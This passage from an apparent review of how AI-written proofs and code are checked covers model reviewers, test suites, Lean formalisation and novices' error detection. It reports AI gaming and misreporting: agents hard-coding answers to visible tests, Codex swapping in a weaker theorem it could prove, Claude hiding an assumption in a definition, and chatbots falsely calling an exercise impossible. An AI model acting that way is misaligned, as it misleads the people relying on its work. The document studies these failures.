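The figures also count affected papers, not errors, so one wrong sign appears as three withdrawals. They leave out failed attempts too, as OpenAI's earlier announcements did. Sutherland wants the company to publish the problems the model failed to solve, but that list would not show how often the model wrote a convincing but wrong proof.

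Incidents also cannot show whether people or models make more mistakes. The Chang case is well known because it was unusual and costly, and the OpenAI case because the whole field was watching. Thousands of smaller errors by people and models have left no public record.

To measure an error rate, someone has to check a whole population or a random sample of it. A team led by Maxim Topaz of Columbia University audited nearly 2.5 million biomedical papers for invented references, as Retraction Watch describes. About one paper in 2,828 cited a nonexistent paper in 2023, rising to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026. The audit could be this large because software can look up whether a cited paper exists, but no such lookup can check whether a script subtracts two columns in the right order.

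## Tests of the checkers: model reviewers, test suites and proof assistants

Models produce work faster than experts can read it, so researchers leave part of the checking to software. They can run a test suite on a program, translate a theorem into a form that a proof assistant can check, or have a language model review a proof. A checker that rejects correct work wastes time, but a false acceptance, in which it accepts incorrect work, does more damage because later work will build on it.

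### Seven wrong proofs that passed review

Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection*, tried to automate proof grading. OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS wrote 24 proofs for each of two hard problems from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad. GPT-5 then judged the 48 proofs. All of them contained critical errors, but it accepted seven (14.6%).

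GPT-5 was much stronger than the model that wrote the proofs, but it accepted wrong ones even when the researchers gave it a correct solution to compare against. On a standard benchmark of graded proofs, the leading models at the time agreed with the human graders in more than 90% of cases. GPT-5 is now an old model and the 48 proofs cover only two problems, so newer reviewers may well accept wrong proofs at a different rate.

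### What an acceptance is worth

The share of accepted proofs that are correct depends on how many of the candidates are wrong, even when the reviewer accepts only 14.6% of wrong proofs (7 in 48). Suppose a model writes 1,000 proofs and 50 of them are correct. A reviewer that accepts 90% of correct proofs and 14.6% of wrong ones would accept 45 correct proofs and about 139 wrong ones, so only about a quarter of the 184 accepted proofs would be correct.

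In general, if a share *π* of the candidates is correct, and the reviewer accepts a share *a* of the correct ones and a share *f* of the wrong ones, then

share of accepted proofs that are correct = *πa* / (*πa* + (1 − *π*)*f*)

The same reviewer looks very different on easier problems:

| Correct among 1,000 candidates | Correct proofs accepted | Wrong proofs accepted | Share of accepted proofs that are correct |
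|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 45 | 139 | 25% |
| 200 | 180 | 117 | 61% |
| 500 | 450 | 73 | 86% |
| 800 | 720 | 29 | 96% |

The 90% is an assumption, but even a reviewer that accepted every correct proof would raise the 25% only to 27%.

Researchers who ask for many attempts at an open problem and keep whatever the reviewer accepts face the odds in the top row, or worse. For 90% of the accepted proofs in that row to be correct, the reviewer could accept at most five of the 950 wrong ones, about 0.5%. To show that a reviewer's error rate is that low, a test would need nearly 600 wrong proofs, and the reviewer would have to reject all of them. The tests of reviewers on hard proofs described here are far smaller.

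### Whether repeated review helps

If GPT-5 had an independent 14.6% chance of accepting any wrong proof at each reading, a majority vote of five readings would accept only about 2.5% of wrong proofs. But Mahdavi and colleagues report that a majority vote of five did not solve the problem. The most likely explanation is that the model accepts certain wrong proofs nearly every time and the rest almost never. Voting on puzzle moves failed for the same reason when a model consistently got a particular move wrong.

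Mahdavi and colleagues averaged the scores of several models to pick the best of eight proofs. The average was generally no better than the best single model, although one model might notice errors that another misses.

Telling a second model to attack a proof may work better than asking for its opinion. In *Theorist Toolbox*, Koren (2026) had Claude Opus 4.8 propose results in economic theory while OpenAI's Codex tried to refute them, and ran numerical simulations alongside. The pair caught three of its own false claims, including one that the payments in a proposed scheme would balance. Koren also had Claude write up a result in a single pass, with no second model or simulation. That write-up looked the most finished even though it had been checked the least. This is a single-person project, and Koren warns that the mathematics in the paper remains unverified.

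### Checking one step at a time

A reviewer that reads a whole proof can be misled by a confident style, so some systems check each step separately. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (Sun, 2026) presents an agent that splits a proof into small deductions and tries to write each one out in more detail. For every step, it lists the earlier statements and outside theorems that the step uses. It must prove each outside theorem or cite a precise source, and explain why the theorem applies. If it finds a possible flaw, it rechecks whether the problem is real or only a matter of wording. It accepts the proof only if it has verified every step.

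Sun tested the agent and three simpler reviewers on 21 proofs from the First Proof questions, 11 valid and 10 invalid. To get credit for an invalid proof, a reviewer had to point to a step that was actually wrong. The figures are averages over three runs:

| Reviewer | Valid proofs accepted, of 11 | Invalid proofs missed, of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, whole proof | 8.33 | 2.33 |
| Codex with GPT-5.4, whole proof, told to be strict | 7.33 | 2 |
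| Codex with GPT-5.4, one sentence at a time | 9 | 1 |
| Sun's agent | 8 | 0 |

The agent accepted none of the ten invalid proofs, but ten are too few to show that it rarely accepts one. A reviewer that accepts 26% of invalid proofs would have a 5% chance of rejecting all ten. The much simpler method of reading one sentence at a time also classified 18 of the 21 proofs correctly, so most of the gain over whole-proof review may come from reading in small pieces.

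The agent's three false alarms were fairly harmless. In the two proofs for problem 10, it flagged a division as potentially impossible because a matrix might have zeros on its diagonal. Specialists take for granted that these diagonal entries are positive. An author could address this by adding one sentence, and a novice would learn about an assumption the proof left out.

First Proof's questions and discussion of them are public, so a model may recognise a proof instead of checking it. Sun discarded runs whose logs showed exposure to this material. Gemini 3.1 Pro, given only a one-line prompt to find flaws or gaps, classified all 21 proofs correctly and did better than the agent. But Sun suspects that it was trained on related material, so the comparison may not be fair.

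Mahdavi and colleagues had less success with step-by-step review. The proofs that passed were more often correct, but the method rejected so many valid proofs that its overall accuracy fell. This problem gets worse with longer proofs. If a reviewer wrongly rejects 2% of valid steps, independently, and one rejection fails the proof, it will reject 64% of valid proofs with 50 steps. Errors compound for the checker as well as for the author, so a reviewer that works well on short proofs may reject nearly every long one.

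### Prompts, style and false theorems

The wording of the prompt can matter as much as the choice of model. Mahdavi and colleagues gave a small model, Qwen3-30B, different prompts for judging 204 competition proofs. With a general prompt, it accepted 99.9% of the correct proofs, but only 18% of the proofs it accepted were correct. With a prompt that required more rigour, it accepted 87% of the correct proofs, and 58% of the proofs it accepted were correct. A researcher who is told that a model found no errors therefore also needs to know what it was asked to check.

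Benchmarks can also overstate how well a reviewer understands mathematics. On one set of graded proofs, Mahdavi and colleagues tried a rule that requires no mathematics. It marks a proof correct only if the proof contains a row of three hyphens and the problem doesn't contain the word "triangle". The rule was right 65% of the time, more often than GPT-4.1. It worked because models wrote poor geometry proofs, and because OpenAI's reasoning models, which were right more often than the others, used rows of hyphens to separate sections.

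The researchers then trained Qwen3-30B on graded proofs. Its verdicts on proofs improved, but it became no better at telling which solutions to numerical problems reached the right answer. The researchers suspect that it had learned to recognise features of style, such as missing justifications, without getting much better at judging the mathematics.

Reviewing is even harder when the theorem itself is false. BrokenMath, a 2025 benchmark, gives models theorems that have been altered to be false. According to Koren, the strongest model tested wrote "proofs" of about 29% of them, and countermeasures reduced this tendency but didn't eliminate it. Newer models may do better. A researcher with a conjecture doesn't know whether it is true, but asking a model to "prove this" implies that it is. Asking separately for a counterexample at least directs the model to look for one.

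### Searching for counterexamples

Model reviewers also have their best record with counterexamples. In *Could AI help correct the mathematical literature?*, Castillo-Ramirez (2026) describes using AI to check a few dozen published papers in his areas of research. The AI flagged mistakes in five, and he confirmed all five. Some of its findings were counterexamples to published theorems.

One of the five papers was his own. ChatGPT 5.6 Sol found that the paper's proof of Theorem 17 described certain maps incorrectly, but that the theorem still seemed to hold. His co-author had pointed out the same problem a few months earlier, so the model's finding had independent confirmation.

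Castillo-Ramirez explains that such reports are useful because they are quick to check. If a model's report gives a reason why a lemma fails for *n* = 2, a mathematician can confirm the error in minutes, whereas certifying every proof in the paper could take weeks. When the model accepts a paper, there is nothing specific to check. Castillo-Ramirez does not know how many errors the model missed in the other papers.

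A larger study used the same approach. In Proofs and Prompts' *AI reviews are the new normal* (2026), the mathematician Tim Gehrunger reports that he and his colleagues had GPT-6.1 Sol extract the main theorems of papers on the preprint server arXiv and look for explicit counterexamples. A further step verified each counterexample and classified the error by severity:

| Worst problem found | 656 papers, January 2025 to July 2026 | 137 papers, August and September 2026 |
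|---|---|---|
| No counterexample | 35.7% | 60.6% |
| Gap in the literal wording, though the intent is clear | 27.9% | 21.9% |
| Error with a simple repair | 30.5% | 16.1% |
| Central claim needs reworking | 5.9% | 1.5% |

The percentages in the bottom row correspond to 39 papers and two papers. The earlier rate would have given about eight of the 137 papers, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole fall, but two papers are too few to measure the new rate well.

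Gehrunger thinks authors probably now run an AI check before posting and fix what it finds. Colleagues have told him they do this. He also suggests that a model may have more trouble finding errors in AI-generated arguments, and more than a quarter of the recent papers acknowledge AI use. The counts don't show whether the recent papers have fewer errors or errors that are harder for this model to find. Experts could help settle the question by reading a random sample of the recent papers in which the model found nothing.

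Whichever explanation is right, the percentages are not error rates for the literature. A search for counterexamples can detect a false theorem but not a faulty proof of a true one, and the model may miss some counterexamples. The blog post does not explain who or what verified the counterexamples, so some of the reported errors may not be real. Still, if most of the 39 major errors are real, a cheap automatic search found serious mistakes that the authors had missed.

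### Tests by the author of the code

The usual automatic check for a program is a test suite. Suppose the agent in the coastal example misreads "distance from the coast" as positive at sea. It writes the helper as *c − x*, then writes a test that expects −20 for a station 20 kilometres inland. The test looks independent because the agent did not copy the −20 from the program's output, but it passes because the agent based both the code and the test on the same misunderstanding.

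Hamdi and colleagues found such shared errors in more than a quarter of the wrong finite element programs. If the agent wrote its tests before the code, it couldn't copy the code's output into them, but it could still misread the request both times. A person or a second model that works from the original request, without seeing the code, is more likely to read the request correctly. If the request is ambiguous, the agent and the checker may still choose the same wrong meaning.

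Researchers can use mutation testing to measure whether a test suite can detect faults, even when they don't know the right answers. They deliberately change the program, for instance by turning a plus sign into a minus, and see whether any test fails. If they reverse the sign in the helper and every test still passes, the suite does not check that sign. The method works best for small local faults and would be less useful for errors in the order of steps, such as the leak in the textbook example.

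### Hidden tests, properties and second programs

An agent that can see a test can pass it without solving the problem. In the extreme case, it writes a helper function that returns 20 whenever the coast is at 10 and the station at 30. Hidden tests prevent this because the agent doesn't know which inputs they use. They can also show how far a program falls short of its specification, as they did in SlopCodeBench. A laboratory can likewise hold back a few cases with known answers, such as published reference values or artificial data. If it shows the agent the failed cases to repair the code, those cases are no longer hidden, and the laboratory needs new ones for the next check.

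In a property-based test, the tester writes a rule that every output must obey, and a tool checks it on hundreds of generated inputs. For the helper, the rule might be that any station inland of the coast has a positive distance. The tester doesn't need a list of right answers. If a fault affects 1% of the generated inputs, a run of 300 has about a 95% chance of revealing it. But if the fault affects only a station exactly on the coast, random positions will almost never reveal it, so the tester should add such boundary cases by hand.

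The choice of rule matters more than the number of inputs, because a faulty program that happens to obey the rule will pass a million trials of it. Shuffling the labels would expose the leak in the textbook example, but somebody has to know enough about the method to think of that test, and a novice is most likely to lack that knowledge.

The third option is to have a second program written for the same purpose and compare the outputs. If they differ, at least one program is wrong. Hamdi and colleagues' results suggest that this can work. Claude Opus 5's success rates as an agent imply that three attempts would include both a right program and a wrong one in about 19% of cases (96.5% with at least one right minus 77.1% with all three right). Comparing the programs on suitable inputs would reveal the conflict. All three would be wrong in only 3.5% of cases, and even then they might disagree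 with one another. Writing the program several times may therefore reveal more than asking one reviewer to read it several times.

Agreement between two programs is weaker evidence that they are correct when both follow the same faulty instructions. If a methods section says to select the 100 best predictors and then cross-validate, two careful programmers may both introduce the same data leak and report an error of about 3%. A program checked against an older one can also inherit the older program's faults, as happened in the translation of Bun.

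### What Lean's kernel guarantees

A proof assistant provides a much stronger guarantee than a model reviewer or a test suite. In Lean, a fairly small program called the kernel checks proofs. A model can find a proof by any method, including guesswork, because the kernel's check doesn't depend on how the proof was found. The check is also unaffected by the proof's style, which can mislead a model reviewer.

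A proof that passes the checker shows that its conclusion follows from certain axioms and assumptions, so a user has to know what those are. In Lean, an author can write "sorry" in place of the proof of a step, and the file still compiles, with a warning. An author can also add a lemma they could not prove as an axiom, and every theorem that uses it will pass. Both gaps are easy to find, because Lean has a command that lists every axiom a theorem depends on, including through the lemmas it cites. Unfinished steps also appear in that list.

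A proof assistant can list the axioms a proof depends on, but that list omits assumptions written into the theorem itself. If the hard part of proving an algorithm accurate is a certain inequality, an agent can instead prove "if the inequality holds, the algorithm is accurate". This is a valid theorem with no extra axioms, but it leaves the inequality unproved. An agent can also include assumptions that contradict one another. For example, any claim about whole numbers that are both even and odd is provable, because no such numbers exist. To detect either problem, someone must read the formal statement and judge whether it means the same thing as the informal theorem, a property called statement faithfulness.

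### Theorems that changed in translation

In *AI-Assisted Auto-formalization for Trustworthy Scientific Computing* (2026), Tekriwal, Teranishi and colleagues had agents translate written proofs about numerical software into Lean. One proof needed Taylor's theorem for functions of two variables, which approximates a function near a point from its derivatives there. Codex could not prove it and at first replaced it with the one-variable version.

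The function *u(x, y) = xy* near (0, 0) shows the difference between the one-variable and two-variable theorems. It is 0 everywhere on both axes, so applying the one-variable theorem along each axis gives 0. But at the diagonal point (*h*, *h*) the function equals *h*². The two-variable theorem includes this term through the mixed derivative, which measures how the slope in one direction changes along the other. The method the researchers wanted to verify uses diagonal neighbours on a grid, so it needs the two-variable theorem.

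The researchers had anticipated this kind of substitution and included the line "A faithful sorry is worth more than a dishonest theorem" in their instructions. After they reminded Codex of this line, it restored the correct statement and left the proof unfinished. Aristotle, a system specialised in formal proofs, then completed the proof in about 12 minutes.

A proof about rounding errors took six rounds of correction. The theorem bounds the error when a computer adds a long list of numbers in pairs, then adds the results in pairs, and so on. In the first round, Claude assumed that numbers could be arbitrarily large or small, although computer arithmetic has limits. It also built one of the inequalities it was supposed to prove into its definition of an abstract kind of sum. Someone reading the final theorem would have seen that assumption only by looking up the definition. Later versions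 allowed any number of rounds of addition, whereas the written proof fixed it at log₂ *n*, rounded up, for *n* numbers.

Other translations went well. Codex took 4 minutes and 18 seconds to formalise a rule for rewriting programs, without any corrections. Claude faithfully stated all 11 results in a proof about a standard equation solver. It proved eight and openly left the other three unfinished, which Aristotle later completed. Tekriwal and colleagues conclude that agents are good at filling in proofs once experts have fixed the definitions and statements, but unreliable at choosing them. These are case studies by specialists who supplied complete written proofs, so they do not measure how often agents mistranslate.

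Even benchmarks that use Lean depend on human review of the formal statements. According to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdos*, AI wrote the formal statements for 18 of the benchmark's 68 open problems. Epoch AI staff, who are not Lean experts, reviewed these statements and warn that errors may remain.

The main practical advantage of formalisation is that a person need only read the statement, which takes far less time than reading the proof. Le Duc and Liberti (2025), in *Mathematics with large language models as provers and verifiers*, built a procedure that relies on this. One copy of GPT-5 writes a proof, which a second copy criticises until it accepts the proof. GPT-5 then translates the proof into Lean, and a person compares only the assumptions and the conclusion with the original. Even this comparison took longer than they expected. They had announced proofs for nearly a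 third of 66 open conjectures, but warned that readers should not yet take any of the proofs as correct.

### A correct Lean proof of a faulty argument

If the formal statement matches the theorem and Lean accepts the proof, the theorem is true, but the written proof may still be wrong. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, demonstrate this with the polynomial *p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1*, which is never negative when *x* is at least −1. They gave GPT-6 Astra a written proof based on the factorisation (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)² and asked for a Lean version. That factorisation is wrong, since it gives −1 at *x* = 0, where *p* is 1. Astra found the correct one, (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1), and returned a valid Lean proof.

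The theorem was true and the Lean proof was correct, but a student who took Lean's acceptance as confirmation of the written argument would have kept the wrong factorisation. Bastounis and colleagues explain that this should be expected, because the agent revises its translation until Lean accepts it and no step checks that the translation follows the original reasoning. When the written proof is wrong, the agent can get a translation accepted only by departing from that proof.

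*LeanSide* (2026) reports the same tendency in a system that translates students' proofs into Lean step by step. Experts compared the translations with the originals and judged them unfaithful for 18 of 1,038 correct steps (2%) and 22 of 117 incorrect steps (19%). In 12 cases, the student had made a small slip, such as multiplying matrices of incompatible sizes. The Lean version could not compile with the slip in it, so the system corrected it despite instructions to preserve mistakes.

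The mismatches between the written proof and the Lean code are much harder to see in OpenAI's proof for the Navier-Stokes problem. In one lemma, the paper bounds a quantity using four more derivatives of a function than appear in the result, whereas the closest Lean theorem needs five, which makes it weaker. Elsewhere, both the bound and the method of proving it differ. Bastounis and colleagues say that the Lean code does not confirm the written proof, but they do not claim that the written proof is wrong.

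A researcher who uses only the paper's main theorem can rely on the Lean proof, provided the Lean statement matches the paper's. But anyone who borrows the lemma with four derivatives has to check the written argument, because the Lean proof doesn't support that lemma. Mathematicians often borrow a lemma or a method rather than the main theorem, so they still need referees for the written text.

Some researchers are trying to make the formal proof follow the written one. *Does the Proof Prove It That Way?* (2026) splits written proofs from Euclid's *Elements* into parts before formalising them, so that Lean can check the reasoning as written. *FaithformBench* (2026) also applies this standard of faithfulness to invalid steps. A faithful translation of a false step should be false, so if Lean can prove the translation, the translation must have changed the step.

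### Upkeep of formal libraries

A formal proof can be certain and still be hard to extend. Lean removes one difficulty that agents had in SWE-Milestone, because after a change it can recheck everything that depends on the changed part, and any proof that no longer works fails with an error message. Changes to definitions are riskier. If somebody reverses the sign in the definition of *s(x)*, a theorem about the square of *s(x)* may still compile, and Lean will not report that the definition has changed meaning.

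Formal libraries also need repairs even when nobody has made a mistake. Most Lean projects rely on Mathlib, a large shared library that changes often. When a new version renames or restates a lemma, proofs that cite the old form stop compiling until somebody updates them. Tekriwal and colleagues avoided this by staying on one version of Lean and one of Mathlib, since Aristotle works only with a particular version of Lean. This keeps a finished proof checkable but makes it harder to combine with newer work.

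Agents can now write libraries of formal proofs so large that nobody will read them in full. Koren mentions a machine translation of a topology textbook into formal proofs that produced about 130,000 lines in roughly two weeks. The proof assistant's kernel can check all of it, but a mathematician who wants to build on it has to find the right lemma and understand the definitions behind it.

In the Navier-Stokes code, Bastounis and colleagues found several similar but different bounds on the same quantity, one of which apparently isn't used to prove the main theorem. Such leftovers would count towards verbosity in a program. They don't make the theorem less certain, but a mathematician who wants to reuse one of the bounds must first work out how they differ. One repository can't show whether this is typical of machine-written Lean, and large human-written libraries contain leftovers too.

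A structure designed by people may help. Tekriwal and colleagues told Claude to put each result in its own file and to import earlier results instead of repeating them, which made the proofs easier to audit. They had to design that structure themselves, as Bun's developers did before agents translated their program.

Comparing two fresh agents on the same task late in a project, which would isolate inherited damage in programs, could also measure how well Lean libraries are maintained. One agent would work from a library built by agents and the other from a library organised by people. Because Lean would guarantee that every proof in both libraries was valid, any difference in how much work the new proof took would come from the libraries' organisation and contents.

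## Studies of novices: which errors they miss

Automatic checkers still leave some judgements to a person, such as whether a formal statement matches the theorem or whether a test covers the right cases. That person is often a novice who lacks the training to produce the work unaided, such as a student or a researcher new to programming. Novices can miss an error because they never look at the part that contains it, or because they read that part but don't recognise the error. Telling them to read the code helps with the first problem, but for the second they need to know what to look for.

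### Beginners reading faulty code

In *I Would Have Written My Code Differently*, Zi, Li and colleagues (2025) studied what beginners notice when they read AI-written code. They gave 32 introductory programming students five short Python functions each, from a collection of 40 written by the language model Code Llama. Half of the 40 were wrong. For each function, students first read a description of the problem and worked out what a correct program should return for three inputs. They then read the function and predicted what it would actually return.

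One function was supposed to reverse the letters of each word in a list and then sort the list. Given "cat" and "dog", it should have returned "god", "tac". A faulty version reversed each word again after sorting and returned "dog", "cat". The fault was easy to see because the second reversal was labeled in a comment. A student who traced the code would predict "dog", "cat", but one who assumed that the code matched the description would predict "god", "tac".

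Students succeeded in 32.5% of the 160 attempts, and they did worse on the faulty functions. Zi and colleagues attribute part of the difficulty to automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output. Unfamiliar Python syntax was another obstacle, as was English for non-native speakers. Students who can't read the syntax will fail on correct code too, so the 67.5% failure rate doesn't measure the share of errors they missed. Current models are much stronger than Code Llama and make fewer mistakes on problems this simple, but students would still have to trace the code to find the mistakes that remain.

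### Repairing a fault after a failed test

Beginners are much better at finding errors when they already know from a failed test that the code is wrong. *When AI Is Wrong on Purpose* (Pădurean, Mahapatra and colleagues, 2026) describes a study of 917 students in an introductory C programming course. The students wrote prompts for a small model, GPT-4o-mini, and a teaching platform ran the resulting programs against hidden tests. If a program passed, the platform usually planted a small fault in it, such as counting every negative number twice. The student then saw the faulty program along with the failed test.

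When the first program a student received had a planted fault, the student's next move resolved it 89.9% of the time, compared with 51.2% for faults the model had made on its own. Some students with planted faults asked the model again, which counted as a success if the new program was correct before the platform planted another fault. The model had just solved the task, so it could usually do so again, regardless of what the student understood. The results for students who edited the code themselves are more informative. They fixed the planted fault 92.2% of the time, sometimes after several runs, and the median edit changed four characters.

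That is a high rate of repair, but it is little evidence of how well students detect errors. The course had warned them that the model was likely to make mistakes, and the failed test showed that it had made one. A researcher whose program contains a silent error gets no such warning. Measuring detection would require hiding the test results and letting students decide whether the program was finished.

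Editing was less successful when the model had made the fault on its own. In those cases, 63.3% of first edits produced a working program. Many of these faults began with an unclear or mistaken request, so the student had to rethink the task as well as the code. About 64% of students agreed that they understood their own code better than code from an AI model.

### Working programs that students did not understand

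Students can finish a program with AI help and still misjudge how much of it they understand. For *The Widening Gap* (2024), Prather, Reeves and colleagues watched 21 students in an introductory C++ course write a program that reports whether a user has entered more positive or more negative numbers. The students had 35 minutes and could use ChatGPT and GitHub Copilot, which suggests code as the programmer types. They thought aloud while an eye tracker recorded where they looked.

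Twenty of the 21 students finished, but ten showed signs of losing track of the problem or of their own progress. One copied a solution from ChatGPT and then asked the researcher, "How does a loop stop?", although the whole program depended on a loop. The student then pasted in more code and passed every test.

Another student misread the task and began to check whether the numbers were even or odd. From that start, Copilot generated an almost complete solution to the wrong problem. The student went back to the description several times before noticing the mistake, then finished correctly within three minutes. They may have kept missing it because the code on the screen matched what they already believed.

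In interviews afterwards, some students' accounts of the tools' role did not match the recordings. One student who had taken the solution from ChatGPT said the tool had helped validate their own problem solving. Prather and colleagues call this an illusion of competence. Students who struggled accepted about a third of Copilot's suggestions, and the others about a quarter. Accepting more suggestions may have caused some of their difficulty, but weaker programmers also find it harder to tell which suggestions are good.

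The sample was small and came from one university, and the tools are now old. The lecturer had often discussed wrong answers from ChatGPT and Copilot in class, so these students had heard more warnings than most. They still had trouble applying those warnings to the code in front of them.

Novices don't always find an error even after a test fails. *How Do Programming Students Use Generative AI?* (2025) describes a chatbot that could not solve an exercise and told the student that the exercise was impossible. Other students received replies that contradicted the test results, including an assurance that a solution would work. One student received a correct program but copied only the body of the function, missing a necessary change to its first line. That student submitted the correct answer only after nine minutes and several unrelated requests.

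### Debugging after learning with AI help

Experienced programmers are novices when they use an unfamiliar tool. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports an Anthropic experiment that randomly divided 52 programmers into two equal groups. All had used Python for more than a year, but none had used Trio, a Python library for running several jobs at once. They had up to 35 minutes for two tasks, one of which was to write a timer that prints every second while other functions run. Both groups could search the web, and one also had a chat assistant based on GPT-4o that could write the full solution.

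Everyone then took a 27-point quiz on Trio without AI. The group that had used the assistant scored 4.15 points lower. (The paper reports this as 17%, although 4.15 is about 15% of 27.) That group had not finished the tasks significantly faster on average, though four of the 26 people without AI ran out of time on the second task and nobody with AI did.

The gap was largest on questions about debugging, the skill that matters most for finding faults in generated code. Shen and Tamkin think practice explains this. The median participant without AI ran into three errors during the tasks, compared with one for those with AI. For example, if a programmer leaves out the word "await" when calling certain functions, Python doesn't run them and gives only a warning. Someone who has had to work out what that warning means is more likely to notice a missing "await" later. The researchers had not planned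 to compare question types, so the finding needs confirmation.

Results varied widely with how people used the assistant:

| Use of the assistant | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
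| Had the assistant write everything | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Began with questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Repeatedly had the assistant find or check errors | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |

The people who relied on the assistant to debug their work took the longest and learned the least. But the groups were tiny. Participants also chose their own approach, so those who found Trio hardest may have asked for the most help and would have scored poorly anyway.

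Other trials disagree about whether AI help harms learning. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes an experiment by Contractor and Reyes with 211 people, in which access to an assistant raised scores on a later unaided test by 0.27 standard deviations. The gains were concentrated among people who had used it to explain concepts. In another set of trials, with 1,222 participants, AI help improved immediate performance but made people do worse later without it, mostly those who had asked for solutions rather than hints. In all of these studies, people who asked for explanations did better than people who asked for finished work, but the participants chose for themselves which to ask for.

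Shen and Tamkin measured what people learned in about an hour. They expect agents to have at least as large an effect as a chat assistant, because agents require even less participation, but they did not test agents. Errors are also easier to look for in short debugging questions than in a project with dozens of files.

### What reviewers have to catch

Novices also send AI-written changes to projects that other people depend on. In open-source software, maintainers decide which outside changes to accept, and their comments give a rough indication of what contributors missed. Asdaque, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *Novice Developers Produce Larger Review Overhead for Project Maintainers while Vibe Coding*, analysed 22,953 pull requests that 1,719 people had made with AI agents. The researchers divided each person's total number of commits by the age of their GitHub account, then compared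 the half with the lowest rates to the half with the highest:

| Per pull request | Less experienced half compared with the other half |
|---|---|
| Commits | 2.15 times as many |
| Files changed | 1.47 times as many |
| Review comments | 4.52 times as many |
| Time from opening to merging | 5.16 times as long |
| Acceptance rate | 31% lower |

Asdaque and colleagues conclude that less experienced contributors generate more code and leave reviewers to verify it. The number of comments supports this, but the longer time to merge is weaker evidence because it includes days when nobody looked at the pull request. Some of the ratios also compare small averages. For example, on routine maintenance changes, the less experienced half received an average of 0.86 comments per pull request and the more experienced half received 0.13.

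The study did not compare these changes with ones written without AI, so newcomers may have needed this much extra review before agents existed. It also measures experience by activity on GitHub, not skill, so a scientist with twenty years of private programming would fall into the less experienced half.

The researchers read the 15 most heavily discussed feature requests from less experienced contributors to see what the trouble was. In one, for Roboflow's *inference* project, the contributor kept submitting new time limits to get the tests to finish on the project's servers, probably because they could not recreate those conditions on their own computer. In another, for the error-tracking software Sentry, the contributor had trouble making a user feedback feature fit the project's existing privacy and integration rules. A novice reading only the new lines could easily miss both problems,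 because their causes were elsewhere in the project. These cases may not be typical, since the researchers chose the most discussed ones.

Many contributors may not read the new code at all. *From Prompting to Verification* (Fawzy, Tahir and Blincoe, 2026) describes vibe coding as generating software through ordinary-language prompts and judging it mainly by running it. Running the code exposes crashes and obviously wrong output but not silent errors. In *Your vibe coded slop PR is not welcome*, Saffron (2025) complains from the maintainer's side that AI tools have made code easy to generate but not easy to review.

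### How beginners read proofs and programs

Selden and Selden (2003) asked a small group of undergraduate mathematics students whether arguments written by other students proved a given theorem. The students tended to focus on surface features, and they had very limited ability to tell proofs from faulty arguments.

Inglis and Alcock (2012) recorded eye movements to compare how undergraduates and mathematicians read proofs. The undergraduates spent a larger share of their time looking at surface features such as formulas. The mathematicians more often moved back and forth between consecutive lines, apparently to work out how one followed from the other. Even the mathematicians sometimes disagreed about whether a short proof was valid, so an expert's verdict is not a perfect test of validity.

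For example, a student who checks only the calculations in the faulty proof that *n*² + *n* + 41 is always prime will find nothing wrong. The mistake is in the step from the checked cases to all the others. There is no formula to check there, so the student has to ask what justifies the step.

*Automatic Bias Detection in Source Code Review* (2025) summarises Aljehane and colleagues' eye-tracking analysis of 207 people, in which novices looked at code longer and more often than experts did. Too little looking therefore can't explain a novice's difficulty in such a task. According to *From Tokens to Structure* (2026), studies consistently find that novices read code more or less in order, while experts jump between parts as they follow the program's logic and test their guesses. The evidence on how long each group looks is more mixed.

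A novice who reads the coastal temperature script in order may therefore never open the file with the faulty helper, while an expert who wondered about the sign of the trend would go straight to it. The novice would seem careless for missing the error, although they may have spent more time reading than the expert.

Most of the evidence on AI-written proofs so far is less systematic. *All Quiet on the AI Front* (2026), an account of undergraduate mathematics research in Duluth, warns that an expert might quickly find a gap in an AI-written proof, while a novice might spend a week checking technical details first. The novice in this example checks carefully but in the wrong places. Abouzaid and colleagues noticed that machine-written proofs include detailed routine steps, which give such a reader plenty to check.

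The Duluth account also describes AI systems misjudging which problems were worth attempting, an error that no line-by-line reading can find. In 2026, some students spent a lot of effort on unpromising conjectures that an AI system had suggested. Others gave up too quickly because a system had called their problem difficult, and some succeeded where a system had rated the problem unpromising. These are teachers' observations, not an experiment. But beginners have little basis for questioning such judgements, and a wrong one can waste weeks even if every proof is correct.

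### Fluency as a misleading signal

Teachers and referees have had some reason to trust well-written work, because it usually takes years of study to learn to use definitions precisely and lay out an argument clearly. *Mathematics Graduate Training in the Age of AI* (2026) points out that AI makes work look mathematically fluent whether or not it is correct.

Suppose half the proofs that students hand in are correct, and 80% of the correct proofs and 20% of the wrong ones are well written. Out of 100 proofs, 40 are then well written and correct, and 10 are well written and wrong, so a well-written proof is correct 80% of the time. If a model also gets half its proofs right but writes all of them well, a well-written proof from the model is correct only 50% of the time. A reader who judges proofs by how well they are written will trust the model's proofs too much, even if they judged students'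 work reasonably well.

Surface features may matter so much to novices because they have little else to go on, whereas an expert can ignore the writing and check the argument. Novices may judge code by its sensible function names, neat comments and tidy table of results for the same reason. In Zi and colleagues' experiment, the description of what the function should do may have had a similar effect by giving students an answer before they had traced the code.

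Fluency also affects which errors novices notice. *Can we trust LLMs as a tutor for our students?* (2025) found errors in AI feedback on statistics exams. Some were easy to spot, such as a mention of birds and fish in feedback on a question about owning cats or dogs. Others were wrong explanations of statistical concepts in convincing language. The paper assumes that the convincing errors will do more lasting harm, because students may absorb a false concept without noticing. This is reasonable, but the paper did not measure the effect on students.

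A false concept can also make a student miss later errors. A student who has learned from such feedback that it is fine to select predictors before cross-validation will approve the leaking script from the textbook example.

### When the parts arrive together

Someone who writes a program by hand finishes one function before starting the next, and usually finds its more obvious errors along the way. An agent can deliver twenty functions at once, all apparently working, so a novice has no natural moment to check the first function before the others depend on it.

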